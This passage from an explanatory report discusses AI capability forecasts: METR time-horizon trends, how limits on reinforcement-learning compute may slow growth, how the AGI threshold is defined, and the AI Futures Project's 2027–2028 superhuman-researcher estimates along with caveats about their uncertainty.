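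Growth also needs inputs, and some can grow fast only while they are small. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth partly to reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten in a year without buying more chips. Once the share is large, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Growth had not slowed in METR's November figures, but the argument still applies whenever the share stops rising. Aschenbrenner himself expected total spending to reach its limits by about the end of the decade.

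Extrapolating to AGI also requires deciding what time horizon would count as reaching it. METR says there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do a task of any length that people can. If so, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project's model includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. There is little data for estimating this number, and METR points out that changing it alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

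The same group now expects events much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Extending recent trends in research judgement, in automation at Anthropic and in how much AI helps Anthropic's staff gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate for Anthropic, gave a median of February 2027. Their forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

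The agreement between these methods is only limited evidence, because most of them use data from one company, some of it reported by the company's own staff. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report. After such a large miss, the model's forecasts for 2027 are uncertain and could be too fast or too slow.
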